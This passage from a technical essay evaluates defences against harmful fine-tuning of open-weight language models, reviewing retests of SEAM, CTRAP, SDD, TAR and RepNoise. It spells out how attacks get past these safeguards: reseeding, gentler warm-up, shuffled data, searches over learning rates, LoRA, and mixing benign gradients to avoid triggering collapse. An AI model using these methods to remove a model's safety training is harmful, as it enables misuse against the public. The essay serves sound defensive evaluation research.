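The largest difference is about three points, in SEAM's favour, on open-ended instructions. Wang and colleagues give no spread for these scores, so even this difference doesn't mean much. They also trained both models on exam questions in three areas (mathematics and logic, medicine, and law and politics), and the two models' scores differed by at most 1.4 points. A collapsed model could not have produced these scores, so the collapse is not a response to fine-tuning in general.

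It is harder to judge whether the SEAM model learns as well as the undefended one. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends testing trainability on tasks that a model does badly before training, so that there is a large improvement to measure. The table has no scores from before training, and a chat model may already be good at recognising a favourable film review. Wang and colleagues also don't state the learning rate for the four tasks, which matters because their harmful training also did only modest damage at a learning rate of 0.00002.

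In another, better-controlled experiment, they ran the attack at a learning rate of 0.00005 with only ordinary instructions in the training data. The SEAM model's capability went from 50.9% to 51.5%, and its harmfulness score stayed about the same. Harmful examples at the same rate brought capability down to 42.7%, so the data must account for most of the difference. But the test favours SEAM in two respects. The ordinary instructions came from Alpaca, the same collection that Wang and colleagues used to build the trap, and 0.00005 is below the rates at which harmful data causes collapse. The missing comparison is harmless training at 0.0001, where harmful training reduces the model to guessing.

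The users most likely to set off the trap by accident are those whose legitimate data resembles harmful data, such as people training models for security work or content moderation. In the closest test of this case, Wang and colleagues trained the SEAM model on 2,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, each paired with an answer from GPT-5-mini. The model's capability rose from 50.8% to 52.4%. On a separate test, it wrongly refused 8% of safe prompts, down from 16%, and still refused 98% of unsafe ones, compared with 90% for the undefended model after the same training.

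These results are good, but the training used LoRA. In other experiments, harmful LoRA training lowered the SEAM model's capability by only two to seven points, so this form of training rarely brings the model close to collapse, whatever the data. How the model would respond to full fine-tuning on sensitive but legitimate material is still unknown.

Yi and colleagues also claim that CTRAP is selective, describing its trap as dormant until someone attempts harmful fine-tuning. As evidence, they plot the collapse loss, which stays low during purely harmless training, but this plot conflicts with their definition of the loss, as does their plot for harmful training. CTRAP's accuracy on ordinary tasks after harmless fine-tuning is more convincing evidence.

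### Every attack the adversary can afford

The conclusion that the attacker cannot win follows only if the second premise covers every attack within the attacker's means. The attacker has to find only one combination of settings that leaves the model harmful and capable. The developer's claim must therefore be:

for every affordable attack, and every step at which the attacker could stop: H ≤ h or C ≤ c

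*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* defines a strong and a weak form of a similar requirement, for harmfulness alone. Under strong resistance, harmfulness stays within the developer's limit however many training steps the attacker takes. Under weak resistance, it may pass the limit, but only after more steps than the attacker's budget allows. Weak resistance is enough for a claim about attacks within that budget, provided that the developer has estimated the budget correctly. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) likewise assumes that a realistic attacker has a certain training budget and controls the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size).

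The Llama-2 experiment covers a small part of this space. Its 100 attacks on the defended model use only five different settings, each repeated 20 times with different seeds. The repetitions show that those five attacks fail reliably, but not whether attacks with other settings would. The experiment also scores the model only after the last step, so the model may have been harmful and capable at some earlier point, when an attacker could have saved a copy.

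Even the range of learning rates is narrower than *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends. The paper advises researchers to test rates from one too low for the model to learn anything to one high enough to ruin its general ability. The five rates in the main SEAM experiment reached neither extreme. The undefended model already had a harmfulness score of 47.3 at the lowest rate, and it still had a capability of 50.2% at the highest. Wang and colleagues did run some gentler and longer attacks separately.

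The same guidelines call for adaptive attacks, designed by someone who knows how the defence works. An attacker who has read about SEAM knows that the model may lose its general ability, and can look for ways to protect that ability during training.

Wang and colleagues overstate their results when they write that harmful fine-tuning "inevitably" damages the model. Their experiments show that it either damaged the model or left its refusals in place in the Llama-2 attacks they scored against their criterion. Zloczower and colleagues make the general point that resistance at one training length is not evidence of resistance at a longer one.

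The premise is also limited to fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues report that directly editing the weights, without training on harmful answers, succeeded 98% of the time on the SEAM model and 99% of the time on the undefended one. They also tried several adaptive fine-tuning attacks on Llama-2, and none succeeded. They leave to future research attacks that target one particular harmful task while preserving the model's general capabilities, but attackers face a no-win situation only if those attacks fail too.

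## Why one collapsed run does not settle the question

When harmful fine-tuning ends in collapse, it ruins only the attacker's working copy of the model. The downloaded file is unchanged, so the attacker loses one run and can load the original again and train it with other settings.

Safeguards that destroy what they protect work best when only one copy exists. A phone that erases itself after ten wrong passcodes protects its data because a thief cannot easily copy the data first. With open weights, the attacker has a perfect copy before the first attempt and can easily make more.

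The developer gets no second attempt. Zloczower and colleagues argue that building the defence against longer attacks does not make up for this, because the attacker chooses the attack's length after the defence is built and can exceed whatever the developer prepared for. The one thing that helps the developer is that attackers have finite budgets, so the defence only has to hold up to some level of spending.

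### Resistance at a budget

This suggests a definition. Let a be any attack, including the choice of when to stop, and let H(a) and C(a) be the harmfulness and capability of the resulting model. As before, h is the harmfulness that the developer can tolerate and c is the capability that an attacker needs. For a budget B:

R(B) = the highest H(a) among all attacks a with cost(a) ≤ B and C(a) > c

The safeguard holds at budget B if R(B) ≤ h. Leaving the model alone counts as an attack that uses none of the budget, so there is always at least one candidate attack if the released model is capable.

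A collapsed run fails the condition C(a) > c and drops out of the set. It isn't a breach because it can't raise R(B), but it doesn't lower R(B) either, since the maximum depends only on the attacks still in the set. Runs in which the model stays capable and keeps refusing remain in the set, but however many there are, their low harmfulness scores don't change the maximum if another attack scored higher.

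Nobody can compute R(B) exactly, since the number of possible attacks is practically unlimited. Researchers try some of them and report the best result, which is a lower bound on R(B). Hossain and colleagues follow the definition closely. For most combinations of model and attack, they run 40 trials with different training settings, discard every trial in which accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by more than a tenth of its original value, and report the highest harmfulness score among the rest. The choice of cutoff affects the verdict. Their software searches only for harmfulness, and they apply the capability filter afterwards, so some of the 40 trials may produce models that the filter discards. A search that considered capability from the start could find a more harmful model that passes the filter.

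The definition covers every kind of tampering, but a trap that only training can trigger does not protect against tampering that involves no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* confirmed this weakness in a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard.

### How much a failed run can show

A collapsed run shows that one particular attack failed, and that very similar attacks would probably fail too. It is only weak evidence about whether the safeguard would stop other attacks.

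Suppose a researcher picks attack settings at random and every one fails. If a share p of all settings would have succeeded, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can treat a value of p as ruled out if it would have produced the result less than 5% of the time. By that standard, a single failure rules out only values above 95%, and 40 failures rule out values above about 7%. Even after 40 failures, up to one setting in fourteen could still work, which would be plenty for an attacker.

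Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give a more extreme case in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences for image classifiers. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. They conclude that testers have to look for the failure deliberately, as an attacker would.

### An invented example with forty settings

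In a hypothetical example with made-up numbers, an attacker can try 40 different settings on a defended model. The model collapses in 35 of the 40 runs, keeps refusing in four, and becomes harmful while staying capable in one.

The model collapsed in 35 of 40 attacks, or 87.5%. A developer could truthfully report that rate and add that 97.5% of attacks failed. But R(B) equals the harmfulness of the one successful model, so the safeguard is broken for anyone who has the budget to find the setting that produced it.

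How long would finding it take? Suppose the attacker tries the settings in random order without repeating any. If k of n settings succeed, the successes divide the n − k failures into k + 1 groups, which are equally long on average. The attacker has to get through the first group and then make one more try:

average tries to the first success = (n − k)/(k + 1) + 1 = (n + 1)/(k + 1)

With one success among 40 settings, the expected number of tries to find a success is 41/2 = 20.5. With four successes, it is 41/5 = 8.2. The table adds two more invented models for comparison.

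| Invented model | Collapses | Keeps refusing | Harmful and capable | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap, one gap | 35 | 4 | 1 | 20.5 |
| Trap, four gaps | 35 | 1 | 4 | 8.2 |
| No trap, strong refusals | 0 | 39 | 1 | 20.5 |
| Undefended | 0 | 4 | 36 | 1.1 |

The two models with a trap have the same collapse rate, yet one takes two and a half times as many tries to break as the other. The model with strong refusals never collapses, and it takes as many tries to break as the more resistant of the two trap models. The number of tries depends on how many attack settings succeed, which the collapse rate does not determine.

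### The reply that collapse makes the search expensive

The same table also contains the best argument for the defence. The attacker needs 1.1 tries on average against the undefended model and 20.5 against the trap with one gap, about 18 times as many. The attack is still possible, but the defence may not need to make it impossible to succeed.

Henderson and colleagues wanted something close to this from self-destructing models, which they presented as a supplement to access controls and other protections. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* makes a similarly modest claim for its defence, BECON, which slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

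I think the reply is right in principle, though an average of 20.5 tries probably overstates the protection for three reasons.

An attacker who sees a model printing strings of prepositions can stop the run early, though partial damage takes longer to notice. In the example, the attacker goes through an average of 17.5 collapsed runs and two refusing runs before succeeding. If the attacker can spot a collapse a fifth of the way through, the attack takes the equivalent of 17.5 × 0.2 + 2 + 1 = 6.5 full runs. Against the model with strong refusals, the attacker may have to finish every run to find out whether the refusals eventually give way, and the total stays at 20.5. A quick and obvious collapse may therefore protect less than persistent refusals do.

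Attackers also don't have to search at random. In Wang and colleagues' Llama-2 experiments, the defended model refused at the lower learning rates and collapsed at the higher ones. If the 40 invented settings lie in a similar order, with the one success between the refusals and the collapses, the attacker can tell from each failure which way to go next. By halving the range each time, the attacker finds the success in at most six tries. Real attacks vary several settings at once and give less orderly results, but Optuna, the search software that Hossain and colleagues use, also chooses new trials based on earlier ones.

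The attacker also needs to do the search only once. A successful copy keeps working, and its owner can share it or publish the settings so that others succeed on their first try. The 18-fold increase may therefore apply only to the first attacker.

How much the remaining increase matters depends on the time and hardware each run needs. If a run takes an hour on a rented machine, 20.5 runs take less than a day. If it takes a week on a large cluster, they take nearly five months, and some attackers will give up. Forcing attackers to do more runs is therefore a more promising protection for very large models than for the 7-billion-parameter models on which researchers have mostly tested these defences.

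Researchers could measure how much search an attacker needs by attacking the defended model and an undefended control with the same search procedure. They would report how much computing each search used, including failed runs, before it produced a harmful and capable model. Hossain and colleagues come close to this by averaging harmfulness scores across several malicious attacks, and they interpret the average partly as a sign of how much search an attacker might need. But for most of these attacks, the score is already the best of 40 trials, so a model that gives way in one trial can get the same score as a model that gives way in all 40. The average therefore reflects how many types of attack work, but not how hard it was to get each one working.

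### What happened with adversarial examples

Researchers who study adversarial examples have learned to distrust failed attacks as evidence that a defence works. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The standard attack computes how each pixel affects the classifier's loss, then changes the pixels step by step to raise that loss. In the 2010s, many groups published defences that seemed to stop such attacks.

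Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient missing, random or otherwise useless for guiding an attack. Images that could fool the classifier still existed, and with attacks designed for each case, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

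One of the broken defences randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers considered a stronger attack that accounted for many more of the random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Under the strongest attack they tried, the classifier still labelled 32.8% of images correctly. Athalye and colleagues optimised the altered image over the whole range of random choices, and accuracy fell to zero.

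Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claimed robustness of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, both of which had trained the classifier on adversarial images. A failed attack can thus mean that a defence works. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls it nontrivial to distinguish such defences from those that obfuscate gradients. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obfuscation, such as a one-step attack doing better than one with many steps, and other researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case.

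Much of this carries over to collapsing models. Carlini and colleagues define robustness as the average, over images, of the worst loss an attacker can cause with an alteration below a set size. R(B) has the same form. Its capability condition stops a collapsed model that produces harmful-sounding text from counting as a success, just as the limit on alterations stops an attacker from "fooling" a cat detector by replacing the cat with a dog. In both fields, settings that work well on undefended models may be wrong for a defended one. For example, a learning rate that suits an ordinary Llama-2 may be a poor choice for one with a trap in it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that the best step size and number of steps differ substantially between defences, and tells testers to check that they chose suitable values.

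Obfuscated gradients hide the way to a successful attack, while a self-destructive defence leaves the attacker's gradient usable and tries to make following it damage the model. A collapse caused this way reflects a real property of the weights, at least along that route. A collapse from overshooting is closer to the older failures with obfuscated gradients. Carlini and colleagues advise testers whose attack doesn't make steady progress to try smaller steps. If the loss on harmful examples jumps just as the model collapses, the attack was probably overshooting. If that loss keeps falling while the loss on ordinary text rises, the defence is more likely to be working as intended.

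Training length also needs care, because a longer run can turn a harmful and capable model into a collapsed one. The final score alone then makes the longer attack look weaker, even though R(B) cannot fall as the budget grows, since an attacker who can run 1,000 steps can stop at 100. For image attacks, more steps typically help the attacker, so Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. They add that hardly any realistic attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000. Zloczower and colleagues adapt this check to harmful fine-tuning by scoring the model at 21 points during each attack.

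The two fields also treat the attacker's effort differently. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no better than an equally robust one that takes one second. That is reasonable for images, where the question is whether a successful alteration exists within the size limit. For open weights, we already know that a harmful and capable model exists. Fine-tuning an undefended model of the same design for harm produces weights that the defended model could also have, and nothing limits how far an attacker may move the defended model's weights. Every safeguard therefore fails against an attacker with unlimited time and compute, so safeguards should be judged by how much of each an attack requires.

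When an attacker may alter an image without limit, every attack should eventually succeed, so Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to report how large an alteration was needed instead of the success rate. The equivalent measure for a self-destructive defence is the total effort needed to produce the first model that is both harmful and capable, including the effort spent on runs that collapsed.

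## What happens when the learning rate and training length change

When outside researchers repeated attacks on tamper-resistant models using different random seeds, learning rates and training lengths, most of the resistance the designers had reported shrank or disappeared. These retests cover two of the three self-destructive defences, CTRAP and SDD, reasonably well, but they barely cover SEAM, which has the best results in its designers' own tests.

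### What TAR claimed

TAR is an anchoring defence, but its history shows how a model that breaks during an attack can be mistaken for one that resists it. Tamirisa and colleagues applied it mainly to knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The developer first pushes the model's internal activations on such material towards random vectors, so that the model answers as if it had never learned the subject. The developer then simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the starting weights so that the attacks recover as little of that knowledge as possible.

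The measure of success was the score on WMDP, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. A durable safeguard should keep the score near 25%, the level of random guessing, after an attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues described TAR as the first method to withstand the kind of rigorous red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a safeguard) that they carried out. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed retest, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They summarise the original claim as resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on 28 test attacks. In their 2025 abstract, Tamirisa and colleagues make a more modest claim of resistance to hundreds of steps.

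Most of the 28 attacks on the biology safeguard were similar. Twenty of them trained the model on the same collection of biology texts and differed only in settings such as the learning rate, optimiser and batch size. The other eight used three other datasets. Two of the 28 attacks used LoRA and largely broke the safeguard, as the original paper reported, but the paper's main table gave the average over all 28.

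An average can hide the result an attacker cares about. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model scoring 25% and two raise its score to 60%. The average is 27.5%, which looks like a nearly perfect defence, but either successful attack gives an attacker the 60% model.

### New seeds, a standard trainer and a gentler start

Qi and colleagues took the protected version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that TAR's designers had released and reran three of the original biology attacks with the original code, five times each with different random seeds. The designers had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third brought the WMDP biology score back to about 45%. All three figures fell within the range of the reruns, but for every attack, the best of the five runs scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

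The original numbers were therefore correct, but each came from one run of an attack whose outcome varied widely. If one seed in five succeeds, a tester who runs the attack once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail. An attacker who runs it five times with different seeds has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

Qi and colleagues next changed the trainer, the software that carries out the training steps. They replaced the one the designers had written with the one from Hugging Face, a company whose software many people use for ordinary fine-tuning. The same attacks generally became more successful, and their results varied less from run to run. The change used no knowledge of TAR, and an attacker might well have started with the standard trainer anyway.

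The retest also changed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the rate varies during training. Many schedules begin with a warm-up, in which the rate climbs from near zero to its full value. If the rate rises evenly over 50 steps, the first ten add up to only about one full-size step. One of the attacks that had reportedly failed used a short warm-up followed by a constant rate. In the retest, its results varied widely and it sometimes failed. With a longer warm-up and a gradual decline afterwards, it succeeded consistently.

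### Whether TAR worked by breaking the model

To find out why the original settings sometimes failed, Qi and colleagues plotted the loss on the attack data. Under those settings, the loss rose sharply within the first few steps, and the gradients at that point were extremely large. The researchers suspect that these gradients caused large, unintended changes to the weights and broke the model's performance. With the longer warm-up, most of the spike disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

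If this explanation is right, some of TAR's apparent resistance was collapse, although TAR was not designed to cause it. A model that has lost only its knowledge of biology should score near 25% on WMDP, but so would a model that can no longer answer any question. A sudden jump in the loss on the attacker's own data is also typical of overshooting, and smaller early steps avoided that jump here.

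The attack succeeded once the instability was removed, so the instability had probably been stopping it. The evidence that the failed models were damaged is weaker, and Qi and colleagues say only that they suspect it.

These attacks used AdamW, which rescales gradients, so huge gradients need not produce huge steps. But they do mean that the loss is very steep near the released weights, where even a step of ordinary size can do a lot of damage. A warm-up helps whether the steps are huge or ordinary, because it shrinks them.

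An earlier release of the TAR model had a different problem, unrelated to training. It scored about 25% on WMDP when graded only on which answer letter it favoured for its first word. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and had GPT-4o or a person read the full answers, the score rose above 45% without any attack. The model had kept much of the knowledge but gave its answers in a form that the first method didn't register. The designers' second release no longer showed this jump, though it had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

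### RepNoise and the order of the examples

Qi and colleagues also retested RepNoise, one of the information-removal defences. Its designers had reported that a protected Llama-2-7B still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful pairs. The designers had tested a fairly narrow range of learning rates and acknowledged that high rates could break the defence.

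The original code gave the model its training examples in the same order every time and involved no other randomness. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published results when they kept that order. When they shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the most harmful run at two of the three learning rates produced a model almost as harmful as an undefended one. With the Hugging Face trainer, the attacks broke the defence more consistently and left the protected model about as vulnerable as the undefended one.

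RepNoise failed with the data in a different order, even when the learning rate and amount of training stayed the same. Its designers had tested only one of the enormous number of possible orderings, and the defence happened to work with that one.

An attacker would try raising the learning rate against RepNoise, which is known to give way at high rates, and lowering it against a self-destructive defence, which tends to ruin the model at high rates. A tester who wants to compare the two fairly has to try both higher and lower rates.

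Qi and colleagues accept that TAR and RepNoise may still make attacks harder in some cases. They ask designers to say which attacks a safeguard should withstand and to test it thoroughly against those attacks. They compare this to the safety rating of a household safe. One common rating certifies that a safe can hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of ordinary burglary tools, not that it is impossible to open.

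### Six defences over three epochs

Zloczower and colleagues asked what happens if the attacker keeps training. They applied six defences to four chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B). Two of the defences, CTRAP and SDD, are self-destructive. The other four, Vaccine, VAA, Booster and SAM-unlearning, are anchoring defences.

They then attacked each of the 24 defended models at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, for a total of 72 attacks. They ran another 12 attacks on the undefended originals. Every attack used LoRA to train the model for three epochs (full passes) on a set of 9,000 harmful pairs. This took 3,375 steps, compared with 250 in Wang and colleagues' default attack on SEAM.

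Most earlier studies scored a model once, after the last step. Zloczower and colleagues saved 21 copies during each attack, more frequently at the beginning, and scored all of them. They plotted the model's harmfulness and capability against the amount of training, and they call these graphs cost curves. The harmfulness score is the average StrongREJECT rating of the model's answers to 1,000 requests that the attacker had not trained on. The capability score comes from 600 multiple-choice questions.

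The defended model was more harmful after each of the 72 attacks than it was on release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520.

The count of 72 out of 72 includes any rise in the score, even one of 0.022, which would make no practical difference to an attacker. It also doesn't compare the defended models with undefended ones. The average rise is more informative than the count, and the final scores are the most informative of the three. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the undefended model ended at 0.528 and the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, so an attacker would have gained almost nothing by starting with an undefended copy.

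The attack on Llama-2 protected by Vaccine clearly succeeded. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.013 in the model the developer would have released to 0.393 after the attack. Capability, measured by how well the model answers general questions, also rose, from 0.451 to 0.537.

Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly delay harmful fine-tuning. Their curves suggest that even the delay is often short. In most of the attacks on defended models, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over about the same amount of training as in the undefended model. The defences had therefore usually broken before the second and third epochs, in an attack of ordinary length.

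Each step in the first epoch uses eight new examples, so a longer attack also trains on more varied data. The attacker repeats examples only in the second and third epochs. The experiment therefore shows that these defences fail against a larger attack, but it can't fully separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more examples.

### CTRAP and SDD under the longer attack

Each defence faced 12 of the 72 attacks, one for each combination of four models and three learning rates. Models defended with CTRAP or SDD ended all 12 more harmful than they began. On Llama-3.1, every defended model, including those two, finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

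The most detailed published figures for CTRAP come from Zephyr at the highest learning rate. Harmfulness on StrongREJECT rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while the capability score fell by about seven points to 0.501, far short of collapse. CTRAP is designed to make the attacked model repeat "error", but a model that mostly did so could hardly average above 0.5 on StrongREJECT.

This agrees with the designers' results on Llama-2, where CTRAP had largely failed once the attack used 500 harmful examples. Zloczower and colleagues used 18 times as many. If an attack gets past the first few hundred steps without triggering the trap, the trap may no longer work.

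The SDD result is also a poor match for the original evidence. Chen and colleagues' attacks on Llama-2 used at most 100 harmful examples and left a model that was mostly harmless and performed close to random guessing. After an attack with 9,000 examples, the SDD version of Llama-3.1 was about as harmful as an undefended model. Its StrongREJECT score suggests that the text was still readable, but the score doesn't measure how much general knowledge the model kept.

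These results may not settle how well either method works, because the tested versions were chosen differently. Zloczower and colleagues tried several configurations for each of four defences, including SDD, and chose one that combined low harmfulness with good capability. For CTRAP, they used the last copy saved by its training run. CTRAP is sensitive to its settings, so a better-tuned version might have lasted longer.

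The attack also used LoRA, which did little damage even to the SEAM model in Wang and colleagues' tests. Full fine-tuning might have triggered CTRAP's or SDD's trap where LoRA didn't. That would show that the traps can work, but they would still give a developer little protection, because an attacker can choose LoRA.

### The exception on Zephyr

One defence, VAA, withstood the attacks on one model, Zephyr. VAA is a robust-basin method that puts extra emphasis on the examples the model handles worst, and it kept Zephyr's harmfulness at or below 0.069 at every checkpoint and learning rate. Zephyr was not an easy model to protect, since the undefended version was already more harmful on release than most of the defended versions.

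The protection lowered the model's capability score before any attack, to 0.425 from 0.664 for the ordinary Zephyr. Everyone who downloaded the VAA model would have had this weaker version, including people with no interest in misusing it. Harmful training at the highest learning rate lowered the score further, to 0.378. The low harmfulness score may partly reflect this weakness, since StrongREJECT scores also depend on the quality of an answer.

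VAA did worse on Qwen3. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241 by the end, as the model lost capability. Scoring only the final model would have missed the peak.

The study has other limits, most of which Zloczower and colleagues list. They ran each attack with a single seed, although Qi and colleagues had already found that the seed can decide the outcome. They used one dataset and one training objective, and tested six of the fifteen defences in their survey, none of them from the information-removal group. They measured capability with 600 questions that they had also used in choosing the configuration for four of the defences. VAA might also have failed on Zephyr with more than three epochs of training.

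The cost curves also don't show the least training that would break a defence. Each learning rate followed a schedule planned for the full 3,375 steps, with a warm-up that lasted about a tenth of the run, so a copy saved at step 100 comes from an attack whose learning rate was still rising. An attacker who planned to stop at step 100 would raise the rate much sooner and might get further.

### Forty settings for each attack

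A fixed set of three learning rates can still miss the setting that works. Hossain and colleagues used a wider, automated search. For most of their attacks, it covered a thousandfold range of learning rates and six training lengths between 16 and 1,024 steps, as well as different schedules, prompt formats and, for LoRA, adapter sizes. It tested 40 combinations for most pairings of a model and an attack.

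The first experiment tested 21 open-weight models, with up to about 8 billion weights, against nine kinds of tampering. Sixteen were ordinary models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences such as TAR. The most successful attack on each model produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while staying within the study's limit on lost capability.

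TAR did slightly better than the other defended models. Its worst score was 0.12 below that of the undefended Llama, and it refused 38% of requests on average after the malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the undefended model. This suggests that TAR's training does more than make the first steps of an attack unstable, because a search over schedules and learning rates would often have found ways around that instability. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended Llama. Part of the gap arose because it often failed to give its answer as a letter, and the rest came from wrong answers.

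Hossain and colleagues included SDD in a second experiment, where they applied seven defences to three models, again giving 21 models. They used the settings recommended in the original papers and repeated the attacks and searches. On both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, SDD's average score over the malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's average. The undefended Llama averaged 0.85, so the SDD version averaged at least 0.81.

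This is stronger evidence against SDD than the cost curves. The scores come only from trials that passed the study's capability filter, so these models had kept most of their general ability. For a typical malicious attack, some combination of settings must have taught the SDD model to comply without causing the collapse. These results are compatible with Chen and colleagues' results, because SDD may well collapse under the attack its designers chose even if 40 trials are enough to find another one that works.

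Because each score is the best of 40 trials, SDD may still have reduced the number of settings that succeed. If so, the attacker needed some extra runs, but these take only a modest amount of compute on an 8-billion-parameter model with at most 1,024 steps per run.

Model size alone doesn't seem to prevent tampering. Hossain and colleagues also ran 30-trial searches on the undefended Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. With the same kind of LoRA attack, the 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Each trial takes more compute on a bigger model, but these two were no harder to tamper with for an attacker who could run the trials.

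### A weaker attack that some defences survive

Some of the defences had originally been tested against much weaker attacks, so Hossain and colleagues ran a weaker attack on two of them, Booster and a second implementation of TAR. The attack lasted at most 64 steps, and only 2% of its training data was harmful. This time they searched for good settings for the defence as well as for the attack.

With tuned settings, Booster lowered the harmfulness score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, close to complete protection, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. The TAR implementation lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After the full-strength LoRA attack, however, the score was 0.82 or higher for every version of both defences.

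Booster's usefulness on Qwen3 therefore depends heavily on the size of the attack. It was very useful against the weakened attack, which resembles a company fine-tuning on data with a little harmful material mixed in. Someone who has the weights and wants a harmful model has no reason to limit the attack this way. The comparison changes both the amount of harmful data and the number of steps, so we can't tell from it which mattered more.

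This test did not include CTRAP, SDD or SEAM. It would be useful to test whether a self-destructive defence can protect against small attacks in the same way, since a short attack with little harmful data may also be too weak to trigger the collapse.

### SEAM's long, slow runs

The best evidence that a self-destructive defence can survive a change of learning rate comes from Wang and colleagues, who designed SEAM. Besides running the 250-step attacks described earlier, they trained SEAM models at lower learning rates for up to 50,000 steps. Harmfulness stayed below 10 on their scale of 0 to 100.

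At first sight, a very low learning rate might seem to make this an easy test. A simple calculation gives a better idea of how much training it involves. The total length of all the steps is roughly:

total step length = learning rate × number of steps

An attack with 50,000 steps has 200 times as many steps as one with 250. If the longer attack uses 1/200 of the shorter one's learning rate, the learning rate summed over all steps is the same for both. At any higher rate, the longer attack has the larger sum. With AdamW, this sum is a rough limit on how far a weight can move, so a long attack with a low learning rate can move the weights as far as a short one with a high learning rate.

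In SEAM's long runs, even a very large number of small steps didn't produce a harmful model. This counts against the idea that SEAM works only because large steps overshoot. TAR seems to have had that weakness, since a gentler start was enough to get past it.

A harmfulness score below 10 could mean either that the model was still refusing or that it had gradually stopped working. If it was still refusing, the slow runs may have tested SEAM's anchoring more than its trap.

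Moderate learning rates, just below the one at which the Llama-2 model collapsed, may be more revealing. Wang and colleagues' main attacks at these rates lasted only 250 steps. If longer training weakens the model's refusals before it destroys its abilities, the attack succeeds. Slow runs at low rates don't test whether this happens.

The long runs also can't support a general claim that SEAM is safe at every learning rate, because two of the other models that Wang and colleagues defended failed at one of the five rates.

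Neither Zloczower and colleagues nor Hossain and colleagues tested SEAM, but Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) did in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. Their fine-tuning attack still succeeded on well over half of the test prompts. However, they trained SEAM on different data than Wang and colleagues did, and their attack mixed harmful examples with many more harmless ones. Their result therefore shows little about how Wang and colleagues' models would respond to longer or slower training on harmful data alone.

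Tests of other defences give a reason to want SEAM's result repeated independently. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best result confirmed by outside testers was several hundred. SEAM's 50,000 steps are at the top of the designers' range. Its coupling of harmful and ordinary gradients gives a better reason to expect lasting resistance than SDD's unrelated answers do, and the ablation experiments support it, but RepNoise also looked durable until someone shuffled the training data.

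## Changing the training data and repairing a collapsed model

An attacker also chooses the training data, and can mix ordinary questions and answers with the harmful examples so that the model is still trained on general skills while it learns to comply with harmful requests. If this works against a self-destructive defence, the model becomes harmful without collapsing.

### When one update lowers both losses

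SEAM sets the harmful gradient g_a against the benign gradient g_b, so that lowering the harmful loss raises the benign one. The attacker wants an update that lowers both. Research on training one model for several tasks gives the condition under which no small update can do this, which *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (2026) writes for two tasks as:

α × g_a + (1 − α) × g_b = 0, for some α between 0 and 1

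If neither gradient is zero, the equation holds only when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Otherwise, some weighted average of them gives a direction that improves both tasks, a result that *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) credits to Désidéri.

Take the earlier example again, with gradient lengths of 2 and 1, a cosine of −0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01. If the attacker adds the benign gradient with weight w, the changes become:

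harmful loss: −0.01 × (4 − w)

benign loss: −0.01 × (w − 1)

Both losses fall for any w between 1 and 4. At w = 2.5, each falls by 0.015, so the attacker makes less than half the progress of a purely harmful step but does no damage. The range narrows as the cosine becomes more negative, because the upper end is 1/cos² times the lower end. This ratio is 4 at a cosine of −0.5 and about 1.2 at −0.9, and at −1 the range disappears.

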